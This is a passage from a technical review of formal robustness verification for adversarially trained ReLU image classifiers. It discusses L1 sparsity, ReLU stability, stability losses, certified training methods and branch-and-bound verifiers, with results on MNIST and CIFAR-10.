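An L1 penalty produces zeros because it grows by the same amount with each unit of weight. Suppose one unit of weight on pixel j raises the correct score by μⱼ on the average training image. The adversary can lower the score by ε for that same unit, so the weight helps only if μⱼ is larger than ε. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can subtract twice what a pixel with μⱼ = 0.05 adds, so the best weight for that pixel is zero.

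Adversarial training is only roughly equivalent to L1 regularization. An ordinary L1 penalty has a constant derivative with respect to the L1 norm, but the adversary's term is inside the loss, so its effect weakens as the classifier becomes confident. With the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the worst-case score, the derivative with respect to the L1 norm is ε/(1 + eᵐ), which is ε/2 at m = 0 but less than 1% of ε at m = 5.

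On MNIST, adversarial training probably also helps by shrinking the weights on some pixels near the edge of the image. These pixels are black in every training image, and the gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so ordinary training without a weight penalty leaves their weights at their random initial values. The adversary can brighten these pixels at test time, and a verifier has to allow for that. PGD also brightens them during training, so shrinking their weights can lower the adversarial training loss.

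Sparse weights help a solver in two ways. Each equation for a ReLU input contains only the terms with nonzero weights, so the linear programs shrink. Bounds also tighten when the L1 norm falls. If no pixel hits the limits at black and white, the input z of a first-layer ReLU ranges over exactly

z(x) − ε‖w‖₁ to z(x) + ε‖w‖₁.

With z(x) = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and an L1 norm of 10, the range is −0.2 to 1.8, so the ReLU is unstable. Reducing the norm to 7 narrows the range to between 0.1 and 1.5, which makes the ReLU stable.

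An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues separates the two effects fairly well. They took a certifiably trained MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, set its smallest weights to zero, and scaled up the rest so that the L1 norm of each layer stayed the same:

| First-layer weights set to zero | Test error | Timed out | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.18% | 16.5% | 312 s |
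| 50% | 4.22% | 10.7% | 196 s |
| 80% | 4.22% | 3.2% | 70 s |
| 90% | 4.93% | 0.8% | 22 s |

In the last three rows they also zeroed a quarter of the output weights. Verification became 14 times faster although the L1 norms had not changed, so most of the gain must have come from the smaller programs and better numerical behaviour. Tjeng and colleagues mention that a wide range of coefficients causes numerical trouble for Gurobi. The network also became somewhat less robust, but this accounts for little of the change, because the share of images with a known adversarial example rose by less than four percentage points while timeouts fell by almost 16.

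The experiment also shows a limit of the sparsity argument. Gradient descent usually leaves unneeded weights tiny instead of exactly zero, and a tiny weight takes up as much space in a linear program as a large one, so the tiny weights still have to be removed in a separate step.

The argument weakens further in deep networks. As long as no ReLU switches, a deep network is linear in its input, and multiplying its layers together gives its effective weights. Adversarial training penalises the L1 norm of these effective weights, which can be small even if the individual layers are dense. In an example that Xiao and colleagues use for another purpose, a network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs the sum of two ReLUs with inputs 2 + x and 2 − x. Both ReLUs are always active, so the output is always 4 and the effective weight is zero. No adversary can change the output, so the loss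 does not favour smaller weights. Yet interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent and bounds the output only between 3 and 5.

Observations of trained networks are consistent with this argument, though they are mostly qualitative. Xiao and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks often have many sparse layers, but give no figures. Croce and colleagues plotted convolutional filters and found that they were clearly sparser in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. On MNIST, however, only networks trained with their own regularizer also had a sparse second convolutional layer, and they think sparsity there matters for fast verification. The linear argument should hold best for the first layer, because the adversary acts directly on that layer.

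### More stable ReLUs

Tjeng and colleagues emphasise stability instead. They counted the unstable ReLUs per image at ε = 0.1, along with the wrong labels that the bounds alone could rule out:

| MNIST network | Training | Unstable ReLUs | Wrong labels ruled out, of 9 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two hidden layers | PGD | 55 of 400 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| convolutional | PGD | 546 of 4,804 | 3.1 | 136 s |
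| convolutional | Kolter and Wong | 121 of 4,804 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| one hidden layer | another certifiable method | 298 of 500 | 0 | 312 s |

In both PGD-trained networks, more than 85% of the ReLUs were stable. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that a robust network must respond little to small changes in an image but still distinguish between different images. A ReLU can help with both if it stays in one phase throughout each image's perturbation set but has different phases for different images.

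They also claim that adversarial training alone makes many more ReLUs stable. Their evidence does not show this, because they also trained both PGD networks with an L1 penalty. They illustrate the claim with the smaller network, where they applied the penalty to the first layer. In that layer, the L1 norm directly determines which ReLUs are unstable. Xiao and colleagues found about 1,518 unstable ReLUs in an adversarially trained network of the same convolutional architecture without the penalty, and 505 with it.

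The claim that adversarially trained networks have more stable ReLUs is also unsupported, since the comparison includes no ordinarily trained network. Tjeng and colleagues plot the number of unstable ReLUs against the radius, but that number grows with the radius in any network, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. The figure of Xiao and colleagues implies that about two thirds of the ReLUs are stable after adversarial training without a penalty. Neither group reports the share for an ordinarily trained network, so it is unclear whether two thirds is high.

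Later results show that the stable share can fall quickly. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained MNIST networks with Mądry and colleagues' method at ε = 0.3. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that has done best in the annual competition, on 1,000 images at three radii, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

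| Radius | Stable ReLUs, 160,000 weights | Proved robust | Stable ReLUs, 1.9 million weights | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 95.0% | 69.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.2 | 65.7% | 86.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 40.7% | 35.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger network, trained at ε = 0.3, still had a PGD accuracy of 91.3% at that radius, but the tool could not show that more than a tiny share of its ReLUs were stable there. PGD training at a given radius evidently does not guarantee stable ReLUs at that radius.

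Part of the collapse may come from loose bounds. A ReLU counts as stable only if the tool can prove it, so the tool may count some of the large network's stable ReLUs as unstable. Bounds loosen with depth. On one network from Xiao and colleagues, interval arithmetic overcounted the unstable ReLUs by 2% in the second layer and by 120% in the third. α,β-CROWN computes tighter bounds, but errors accumulate in them too.

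Liu and colleagues state that adversarial training makes networks more robust but not easier to verify. Their MNIST results show that adversarially trained networks become very hard to verify at large radii. The results include no ordinarily trained networks, so they do not show that ordinary training makes verification equally hard.

The same results also show that a network with more unstable ReLUs can be easier to verify. Liu and colleagues trained a second small network, with about 170,000 weights, once with the method of Mądry and colleagues and once with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. At ε = 0.2, 34% of the ReLUs were unstable in the Mądry network and 72% in the TRADES network, yet α,β-CROWN proved 71% of the images robust on the Mądry network and 86% on the TRADES network. The TRADES network also withstood PGD better, but that does not fully explain the difference, because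 its proved share was still higher relative to PGD accuracy, at about 89% compared with 80%.

### Larger margins

A verifier does not need a tight bound if the margin is large. In the toy network at ε = 1, the solver has to branch because the first linear program guarantees a margin of only −0.5. If the constant in the margin were 3.5 instead of 2.5, the same linear program would guarantee 0.5 and finish the proof without branching, even though both ReLUs would still be unstable.

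This seems to happen often in practice. On the convolutional PGD network of Tjeng and colleagues, an average of 546 ReLUs were unstable, which allows up to 2⁵⁴⁶ combinations of phases. The solver still settled at least half of the images without branching. Most of these results must have been proofs of robustness, since PGD fooled the network on only about 4% of the test set. A small group of hard images took most of the effort. A tenth of the images needed more than 200 linear programs each, and 1% needed more than 20,000.

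The size of the margin means little by itself. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies the margin by ten, but it multiplies the error of the relaxation by ten as well. A more useful measure is the distance at which the margin reaches zero. Croce and colleagues give formulas that apply while the network stays linear around x. For l∞ perturbations,

- the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest value of (s − sᵢ)/‖v − vᵢ‖₁ over the wrong labels i;
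- the distance to the nearest switch of a ReLU is the smallest value of |zⱼ|/‖vⱼ‖₁ over all ReLUs j.

Here s is the score of the correct label, sᵢ is the score of label i, and zⱼ is the input to ReLU j. The vectors v, vᵢ and vⱼ hold the effective weights from the pixels to s, sᵢ and zⱼ, respectively.

The explanations are connected because the L1 norm of effective weights appears in both formulas. Adversarial training rewards a network for increasing the distance to the decision boundary, but its loss does not contain the distance to the nearest ReLU switch, which can grow only as a side effect. Both distances grow if changes to the early layers make the whole network less sensitive to the pixels, but only the distance to the decision boundary grows if the last layers cancel out changes in the hidden ReLUs.

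### Larger linear regions

Croce and colleagues tested whether moving the decision boundary is enough. They trained some networks with their full regularizer, which enlarges both distances, and others with only the part that moves the decision boundary. They then compared the mean Euclidean distance that an incomplete verifier could prove safe with the mean distance at which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded:

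| Network | Regularizer | Proved safe | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | full | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | decision boundary only | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | full | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | decision boundary only | 0.13 | 1.15 |

The attack found adversarial examples at almost the same distance in both cases, but the verifier could prove two to five times more when the linear regions were also larger, so this verifier's results depend on more than the distance to the decision boundary.

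Adversarial training seems to resemble the weaker version of the regularizer. In ten comparisons of ordinary and adversarially trained networks by Croce and colleagues, it always increased the mean distance at which the attack succeeded. Their tables show that the proved distance rose in seven of the ten cases, although they write that it almost never improved. In most cases it did not keep pace with the attack distance. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the attack distance rose from 0.98 to 1.23 while the proved distance fell from 0.34 to 0.25. On the convolutional MNIST network, the attack distance rose from 1.03 to 1.67 and the proved distance from 0.04 to 0.14.

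Most direct measurements of linear regions come from networks with ordinary training. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stays comparable to one divided by the number of ReLUs throughout training. For the 4,804-ReLU network, that would be on the order of 0.0002. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8, so the set of allowed perturbations would span a great many regions. Adversarial training would have to make the regions vastly larger for one of them to contain the whole set.

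*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) measures the density of linear region boundaries near the data. A ReLU adds most to this density when its input is close to zero and changes quickly with the pixels, the same conditions that make it unstable. In a network with 200 ReLUs per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images without adversarial training, the density fell late in training and the network became more robust.

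They also linked density to robustness by proving that, up to correction terms, the density is at least a constant times the average size of the network's gradient. The constant depends on how strongly the later layers amplify changes. Few boundaries near the data therefore imply small gradients. The converse would be more useful here, because adversarial training makes the output less sensitive, which lowers the minimum possible density but may leave the actual density high.

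### ReLUs that switch on the way to an adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues had already considered whether the adversarially trained network is easier to verify because it makes less use of its nonlinear ReLUs. For each instance, they counted the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive from the original image to the adversarial example. They found no statistically significant difference between the two networks, so they rejected this explanation.

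However, on the pairs solved for both networks, the nearest adversarial example was about 4.2 times as far away after adversarial training. If the same number of ReLUs switch along a path four times as long, about a quarter as many switch per unit of distance. At a fixed radius such as 0.1, the adversarially trained network could then have considerably more stable ReLUs, as Tjeng and colleagues believed.

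However, this does not explain why Reluplex finished more often. A minimum-distortion search has no fixed radius, and the solver has to examine larger balls on the more robust network. If about as many ReLUs switch within these larger balls as within the smaller balls on the less robust network, the search is no easier, even though fewer ReLUs switch per unit of distance.

A larger margin does not help much either, because the binary search converges to the radius where the margin reaches zero. The search stops at a precision of 0.001, which is 2.6% of the mean minimum distortion on the ordinary network and 0.6% on the adversarially trained one. The final queries on the adversarially trained network are therefore relatively closer to the critical radius and should, if anything, be harder.

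That leaves sparse weights as the most plausible explanation for the Reluplex counts, although Carlini and colleagues do not report how sparse their networks were. Sparsity could also explain the even larger contrast in L1 distance. The L1 queries add a ReLU for every pixel, which is unstable in both networks whenever the adversary can make the pixel both lighter and darker. If a pixel has little effect on the first layer, the solver should rarely need to split on that pixel's ReLU.

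The phase test is too weak to settle the matter. It compares only the two ends of a path, so it misses a ReLU that switches and then switches back. It also follows only one direction through the perturbation set. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially in networks with only 72 ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues do not report the counts, so the size of any difference is unknown.

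### Why random weights are not enough

Adversarial training may have little effect on how easy a network is to verify. Verification is NP-complete in the worst case, but the worst cases might require precise relationships among the weights. If so, the randomness in any training run would break those relationships and make verification easy.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that noise does not have this effect in general. In its model, an opponent chooses a network and independent Gaussian noise then shifts every weight and constant. Suppose a complete verifier's expected running time were polynomial in the network's size, the precision of its weights and the inverse of the noise level, whatever network the opponent chose. Every problem in NP would then have an efficient randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists consider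 very unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005).

The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The largest output of the network is

(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. It is hard to tell formulas with u = 0 from formulas with u of at least m/10, so the largest output is either m/3 or at most 3m/10. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of m/60 on either side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it stays below this gap with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The noisy network therefore almost always gives the same answer as the original formula.

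These networks also show that neither sparse weights nor a large absolute margin is enough to make verification easy. Each hidden ReLU has at most three inputs, so the weights are extremely sparse, yet verification is hard. The gap between the largest output and the threshold grows with the network, but so does the error of the relaxation. Without noise, the LP relaxation gives an upper bound of m/3 for every formula, because it can set all the inputs to one half, so it never proves that a network stays below the threshold.

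All the ReLUs that represent the formula are unstable, because the perturbation set is the whole range of inputs rather than a small ball around an image. Soltanalian points out that the theorem does not rule out fast verification when the number of unstable ReLUs is bounded or when training creates suitable margins. The theorem also does not predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on real data. It does rule out random variation in the weights as a general reason for easy verification. If adversarially trained networks are easier to verify, the cause has to be some structure that training creates, and only a small number of unstable ReLUs would guarantee easy verification by itself.

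## What had to be added to adversarial training

Adversarial training alone left networks of realistic size almost impossible to verify with the solvers of 2018. On the convolutional MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained with PGD at ε = 0.1, MIPVerify proved 19 of the first 100 test images robust, with an hour allowed for each. The 23 images it decided took about 14 minutes each on average, plus 11 minutes per image to find the bounds.

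Gowal and colleagues did no better with their own PGD-trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They report no verified accuracy for these networks because ten minutes of mixed-integer search per image, and then the LP relaxation, gave only trivial bounds. One of the MNIST networks still classified 98.66% of the digits correctly under their strong attack at ε = 0.1. On a small MNIST network trained with the later Kolter and Wong method, the mixed-integer search finished within ten minutes for all but 3 of the 10,000 images at that radius.

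### Four additions and their effects

Xiao and colleagues made the network verifiable in four steps. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Search time | Time to find bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 651 s |
| + L1 regularization | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s | 79 s |
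| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s | 19 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s | 9.6 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s | 5.0 s |

The verification figures in the first row come from 100 images with a one-hour limit, and those in the other rows from all 10,000 images with a two-minute limit. An undecided image counts towards the average at the full limit, so the fall from 2,970 to 22 seconds partly reflects the shorter limit. The shorter limit does not explain the rise in verified accuracy, because applying it to the first row could only have lowered the 19%.

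Xiao and colleagues used the largest L1 penalty that did not hurt accuracy, and two thirds of the unstable ReLUs became stable. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites a separate finding from 2020 that L1 regularization raises the share of stable ReLUs.

Small-weight pruning sets every weight below 0.001 to zero. It left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, but it halved the search time and cut the time needed to find the bounds to a quarter. These speedups therefore came from making the linear programs smaller.

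ReLU pruning replaces a ReLU with a constant zero if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it, and with the identity function if fewer than 10% leave it inactive. Both replacements are linear, so the solver never has to split on them.

The stability loss made the search 13 times faster, but by then most of the time went into finding the bounds. The average time for both fell by a factor of three, from 16 to 5.5 seconds per image. The table is cumulative, so it does not show what the stability loss would achieve without the other changes.

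The five networks were about equally robust to PGD attacks, with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.4%, but the share of inputs that the solver could prove robust ranged from 19% to 94%.

### The stability loss

Suppose a ReLU's input lies between l and u over the perturbation set. The product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 if the ReLU is stable and −1 if it is unstable, so training could simply reward a high product. Gradient descent cannot use it, however. If a change in the weights moves l from −0.2 to −0.1, the product stays at −1 and the gradient is zero, although the ReLU is now closer to being stable. Xiao and colleagues replace the product with a smooth function and minimise

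−tanh(1 + u·l)

for every ReLU. Since tanh rises gradually from −1 to 1, the loss falls gradually as a ReLU becomes stable:

| l | u | Sign product | u·l | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 0.995 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1.8 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.82 |

The derivative of this loss is −k·u with respect to l and −k·l with respect to u, where k = 1 − tanh²(1 + u·l). In the third row, the loss therefore has a gradient nine times as large in magnitude for l as for u, and l is the bound closer to zero. The factor k is largest at u·l = −1 and has dropped to 1% of its maximum in the first row, so the loss has little effect on ReLUs that are far from stable.

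The loss depends only on the product of the bounds, so it doesn't always reflect how close a ReLU is to being stable. Bounds of −0.1 and 10 give the same loss as −1 and 1, though the first ReLU needs a shift of only 0.1 to become stable. Tsay (2026) makes this objection in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* and penalises the distance to stability directly. The penalty is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable ReLU and zero for a stable one. Tsay's networks stand in for complicated functions inside larger optimisation problems, where there is no adversary and a mixed-integer solver has to search the whole input range. Tsay also penalises wide bounds and the error of the LP relaxation, and reports that such penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with no regularisation.

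Both penalties use l and u at every training step, and computing them with linear programs would be far too slow. Xiao and Tsay therefore use interval arithmetic, which takes only a few matrix multiplications and lets the gradient flow back to the weights. Interval bounds are never too narrow, so the loss penalises every unstable ReLU, but it also penalises some stable ones whose bounds are wide enough to include zero.

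Xiao and colleagues reduced these errors by replacing each ReLU that is known to be active with its linear formula, so that terms can cancel. For the two ReLUs with inputs 2 + x and 2 − x from the previous section, this gives their exact sum. On the ε = 0.1 network trained without the stability loss, it cut the overcount of unstable ReLUs in the third layer from 120% to 37%. At ε = 0.2, verified accuracy was 86.45% without the stability loss, 85.54% when training used the loss with plain intervals, and 89.79% when it used the refined intervals. The refinement takes more memory, so Xiao and colleagues used plain intervals for their largest networks.

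Liu and colleagues dropped the bounds because bounds for one radius shift when the radius changes. Their training uses a search like PGD to look for the permitted image whose ReLU inputs differ most from those of the original image, and then penalises the difference. They report verification speedups of up to 450%. But the search can miss a switching ReLU for the same reasons that PGD misses adversarial examples. They also measure the difference roughly, using the cosine similarity between the two lists of ReLU inputs in a layer. For example, the lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity above 0.999 even though the second ReLU has switched.

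### What the stability loss cost

On MNIST the price in clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) was low, while on CIFAR-10 it was not. The arrows show the change when Xiao and colleagues added the stability loss to a network that already had the other three changes:

| Data, ε | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68% | 95.12 → 95.13% | 91.58 → 94.33% | 278 → 101 |
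| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10% | 93.14 → 93.14% | 86.45 → 89.79% | 198 → 108 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33% | 91.64 → 92.05% | 77.99 → 80.68% | 161 → 102 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12% | 51.58 → 49.92% | 45.53 → 45.93% | 360 → 234 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45% | 31.28 → 26.78% | 7.09 → 20.27% | 666 → 54 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, verified accuracy nearly tripled, but the network now misclassified six in ten unaltered photographs. It is also unclear whether the network became more robust. Its exact robust accuracy was between 7.09% and 31.28% before the change and between 20.27% and 22.74% afterwards, so it may have risen by 15 points or fallen by 11. At 2/255, the loss lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised verified accuracy by 0.4 points. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one.

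Increasing the weight on the stability loss speeds up verification further but lowers clean accuracy. With about four times the usual weight on MNIST at ε = 0.1, verification ran 65 times faster than without the loss, and clean accuracy fell by one point.

The additions also worked less well on a larger network at ε = 0.3. Xiao and colleagues applied them to an MNIST architecture with 48,064 ReLUs and checked the first 1,000 images. At ε = 0.1, the solver decided every image and proved 95.60% robust. At ε = 0.3, it proved only 59.60% robust, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network, although the larger network had higher PGD accuracy. The larger network averaged 251 unstable ReLUs per image, fewer than the smaller one had at ε = 0.1 before the stability loss was added. Xiao and colleagues note that some searches took a long time despite having few binary variables, and leave the reason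 as an open question.

### Training on a certified bound instead

Certifiably trained networks need few of these additions. Tjeng and colleagues found that verification took 3.5 seconds per image on a certifiably trained convolutional network and 136 seconds on a PGD-trained network with the same architecture, even though the PGD-trained network was trained with an L1 penalty.

A PGD-trained network of this architecture comes close with all four of Xiao and colleagues' additions, taking 5.5 seconds per image on similar hardware. Its verified accuracy is still lower (94.33% versus 95.62%), but its clean accuracy is higher (98.68% versus 98.11%).

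The networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with intervals hardly need a solver. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, interval arithmetic alone proved 91.79% of the images robust, and ten minutes of mixed-integer search per image raised this to only 91.95%. Their training was also faster than adversarial training with seven PGD steps, taking 3.5 seconds instead of 8.5 for one pass through the MNIST training images on the small network.

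Certifiable training gives lower clean accuracy than PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with intervals classified 49.49% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.67% for the PGD-trained network.

### Mixing the two losses

Most recent methods combine adversarial and certifiable training to keep some of the accuracy of one and the provability of the other. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, studied losses that slide from the adversarial loss, at the point PGD finds, to the certified loss, which interval arithmetic guarantees, as a single parameter α goes from 0 to 1. They tried three simple ones:

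- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight 1 − α on the adversarial loss and α on the certified one.
- CC-IBP averages the margins in the same way and computes the loss from the result.
- Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses after raising them to the powers 1 − α and α.

In the toy network at ε = 1, the smallest margin PGD finds is 0.5, but interval bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −1.5. With the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the adversarial loss is 0.47 and the certified loss is 1.70. At α = 0.5, the three methods give losses of 1.09, 0.97 and 0.90.

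The best α depended heavily on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, it was between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 but around 0.5 at 8/255. A small weight on the certified term is therefore enough for a modern branch-and-bound verifier to verify robustness effectively at small radii, but larger radii require a much larger weight.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether the best mixture is the one closest to the exact worst-case loss, which they estimated with 15 seconds of branch and bound per wrong label. They found that it is not, because the best networks at 2/255 came from losses above the estimate and the best at 8/255 came from losses below it.

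Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the certified term but change the adversarial one. They first train a "teacher" network with PGD. A second network, the student, then learns to give the same probabilities on adversarial images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones, while the certified term keeps its interval bounds tight. The table sets this method, AD-CERT, beside the earlier ones on CIFAR-10:

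| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with all four additions (Xiao and colleagues) | 61.12% | 45.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% |
| Intervals (Gowal and colleagues) | 70.16% | 50.02% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues) | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

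The groups used different architectures and verifiers, so the training method does not account for all of the progress. De Palma and colleagues also chose their settings using the test images, which is common in this field and slightly inflates results. Still, the newer methods beat the 2018 additions on both measures at both radii. At 8/255, progress since 2023 has been slow.

Networks trained with adversarial training alone, like the teachers, are still hard to verify. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for each teacher, with 1,000 seconds per image, and it could not prove robustness on any of them, even on MNIST at ε = 0.1. They record the teachers' verified accuracy as roughly zero, but ten images are too few to establish that. If a fifth of the test set were provable, a sample of ten would contain no provable image about one time in nine. The student on MNIST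 at ε = 0.1 had a verified accuracy of 98.53% and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy compared with its teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student lost almost 20 points of clean accuracy.

### Whether the altered networks stand in for ordinary ones

These alterations are no problem for someone who wants to use a robust network, because the proof covers the network that is deployed. They matter if the aim is to learn whether adversarial training itself works. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that verifying a network trained for stability does not verify the original one. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and looks for ReLUs that become stable within the smaller regions a verifier examines during its search.

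The objection applies even to small-weight pruning, the mildest of the changes. In the network with 4,804 ReLUs, each ReLU in the last hidden layer has 1,568 inputs. If all those inputs were equal to 1, removing weights of up to 0.001 could shift their weighted sum by as much as about 1.6. A proof for the pruned network therefore does not automatically carry over to the unpruned one.

The MNIST results at ε = 0.1 nevertheless give some reason to think that the additions changed the true robustness very little. Combining the solver's results with PGD gives these ranges for exact robust accuracy:

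| Network | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with L1 regularization | 82.17–95.25% |
| + small-weight pruning | 89.13–94.93% |
| + ReLU pruning | 91.58–94.45% |
| + stability loss | 94.33–94.38% |

Each range contains all the ones below it, so the true figure may be about 94.35% for every network. The network with only L1 regularization could be anywhere from 12 points less robust than the final one to 0.9 points more robust. The 19 proofs for the network without L1 regularization rule out very little.

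On CIFAR-10, the case for treating the altered network as a stand-in is much weaker. In the work of Melis and colleagues, the teacher network kept 41.99% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, while the student kept 36.69%, about five points less. The verifier proved robust accuracy of 35.84% for the student, but this is not a lower bound on the teacher's robustness.

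## Newer complete verifiers on larger adversarially trained networks

A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi bounds every branch of its search with a linear program. On a larger network, each linear program has more constraints, and every additional unstable ReLU can double the number of branches. Linear programming algorithms run on ordinary processors and are hard to adapt to graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. On the PGD-trained network of Xiao and colleagues, finding the bounds alone took 11 minutes per image.

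Since 2021, the leading verifiers have replaced most of these linear programs with GPU calculations that take much less compute. This has made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster, but the verifiers still cannot verify most networks trained with adversarial training alone.

### What linear programs can prove without branching

A verifier could avoid the exponential search by using the LP relaxation alone, without branching. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how tight the resulting bounds can be. They showed that the LP-based incomplete verifiers of the time all approximate the same linear program, in which each unstable ReLU is bounded above by the sloping line that Ehlers used in Planet. No method of this kind can give a tighter bound than the exact solution of that program.

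The experiments solved the program exactly to find the limit. This takes two linear programs for every hidden ReLU, to find its bounds, and then one for every wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

On ten MNIST images, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxation could prove safe. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. The true minimum distortion lies between the two distances, so these ratios do not show whether the proof or the attack was further off. On the small, ordinarily trained networks for which Tjeng and colleagues had exact distances, incomplete verifiers proved less than half the true distance, so the relaxation probably accounts for much of the gap.

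Salman and colleagues also ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on the MNIST test set, with a one-hour limit. The table shows their PGD-trained networks, each tested at the radius used in training. The middle three columns give verified accuracy, and the last gives the upper bound from PGD and the solver together.

| Network, ε | Fast approximation of the LP | Exact LP relaxation | Mixed-integer solver | Upper bound |
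|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 ReLUs, 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.82% |
| 2 × 100 ReLUs, 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62% | 93.89% |
| 2 × 100 ReLUs, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| 1 × 500 ReLUs, 0.1 | 32.50% | 39.86% | 69.19% | 85.64% |

In the third row, solving the linear program exactly adds about 10 points to the fast approximation, and branching adds another 27. Even so, the solver left 18% of the images undecided on a network with only 200 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues had decided every image at the same radius on a network twice that size, but they had trained it with an L1 penalty and at a larger radius of 0.15.

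On the network with one hidden layer, the solver found adversarial examples for almost 3% of the test set after PGD had failed to find any. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone was 88.49%, so PGD missed at least 28% of the vulnerable images.

The same experiments include ordinary networks with two layers of 100 ReLUs, which allows a cleaner test of whether adversarial training makes verification easier. At ε = 0.05, the solver proved robustness for 94% of the images that had survived every attack on the adversarially trained network, but only 13% of those on the ordinary one. Across the whole test set, 5% of images remained undecided on the adversarially trained network and 41% on the ordinary one, even though attacks had settled more images on the ordinary network. In the comparison by Croce and colleagues, adversarially trained networks usually had more undecided images, so the effect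 of adversarial training on the undecided total evidently depends on the network and the radius.

### Replacing the linear program

Salman and colleagues suggested combining relaxation with branching as one way to overcome the limit. This requires a bound that can be computed quickly enough for a huge number of branches, and CROWN, an incomplete verifier from 2018, provides one. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line above or below it, whichever gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Starting from the margin, it substitutes these lines layer by layer until only a linear function of the pixels remains. The minimum of a linear function over an l∞ ball has a simple formula, so CROWN can compute the bound without a solver.

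In the toy network at ε = 1, both ReLUs lower the margin, so CROWN uses the upper lines r₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2 and r₂ ≤ 1 + z₂/2. Substituting them gives

m ≥ 2.5 − (1 + z₁/2) − (1 + z₂/2) = 0.5 − x₁,

which is at least −0.5 over the square. The linear program gave the same bound. In larger networks CROWN's bound is often looser, but computing it takes only matrix multiplications, and a GPU can do these for many branches at the same time.

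The simplest form of CROWN fixes every line in advance. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows what this can cost. Suppose its margin is

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − x/2,

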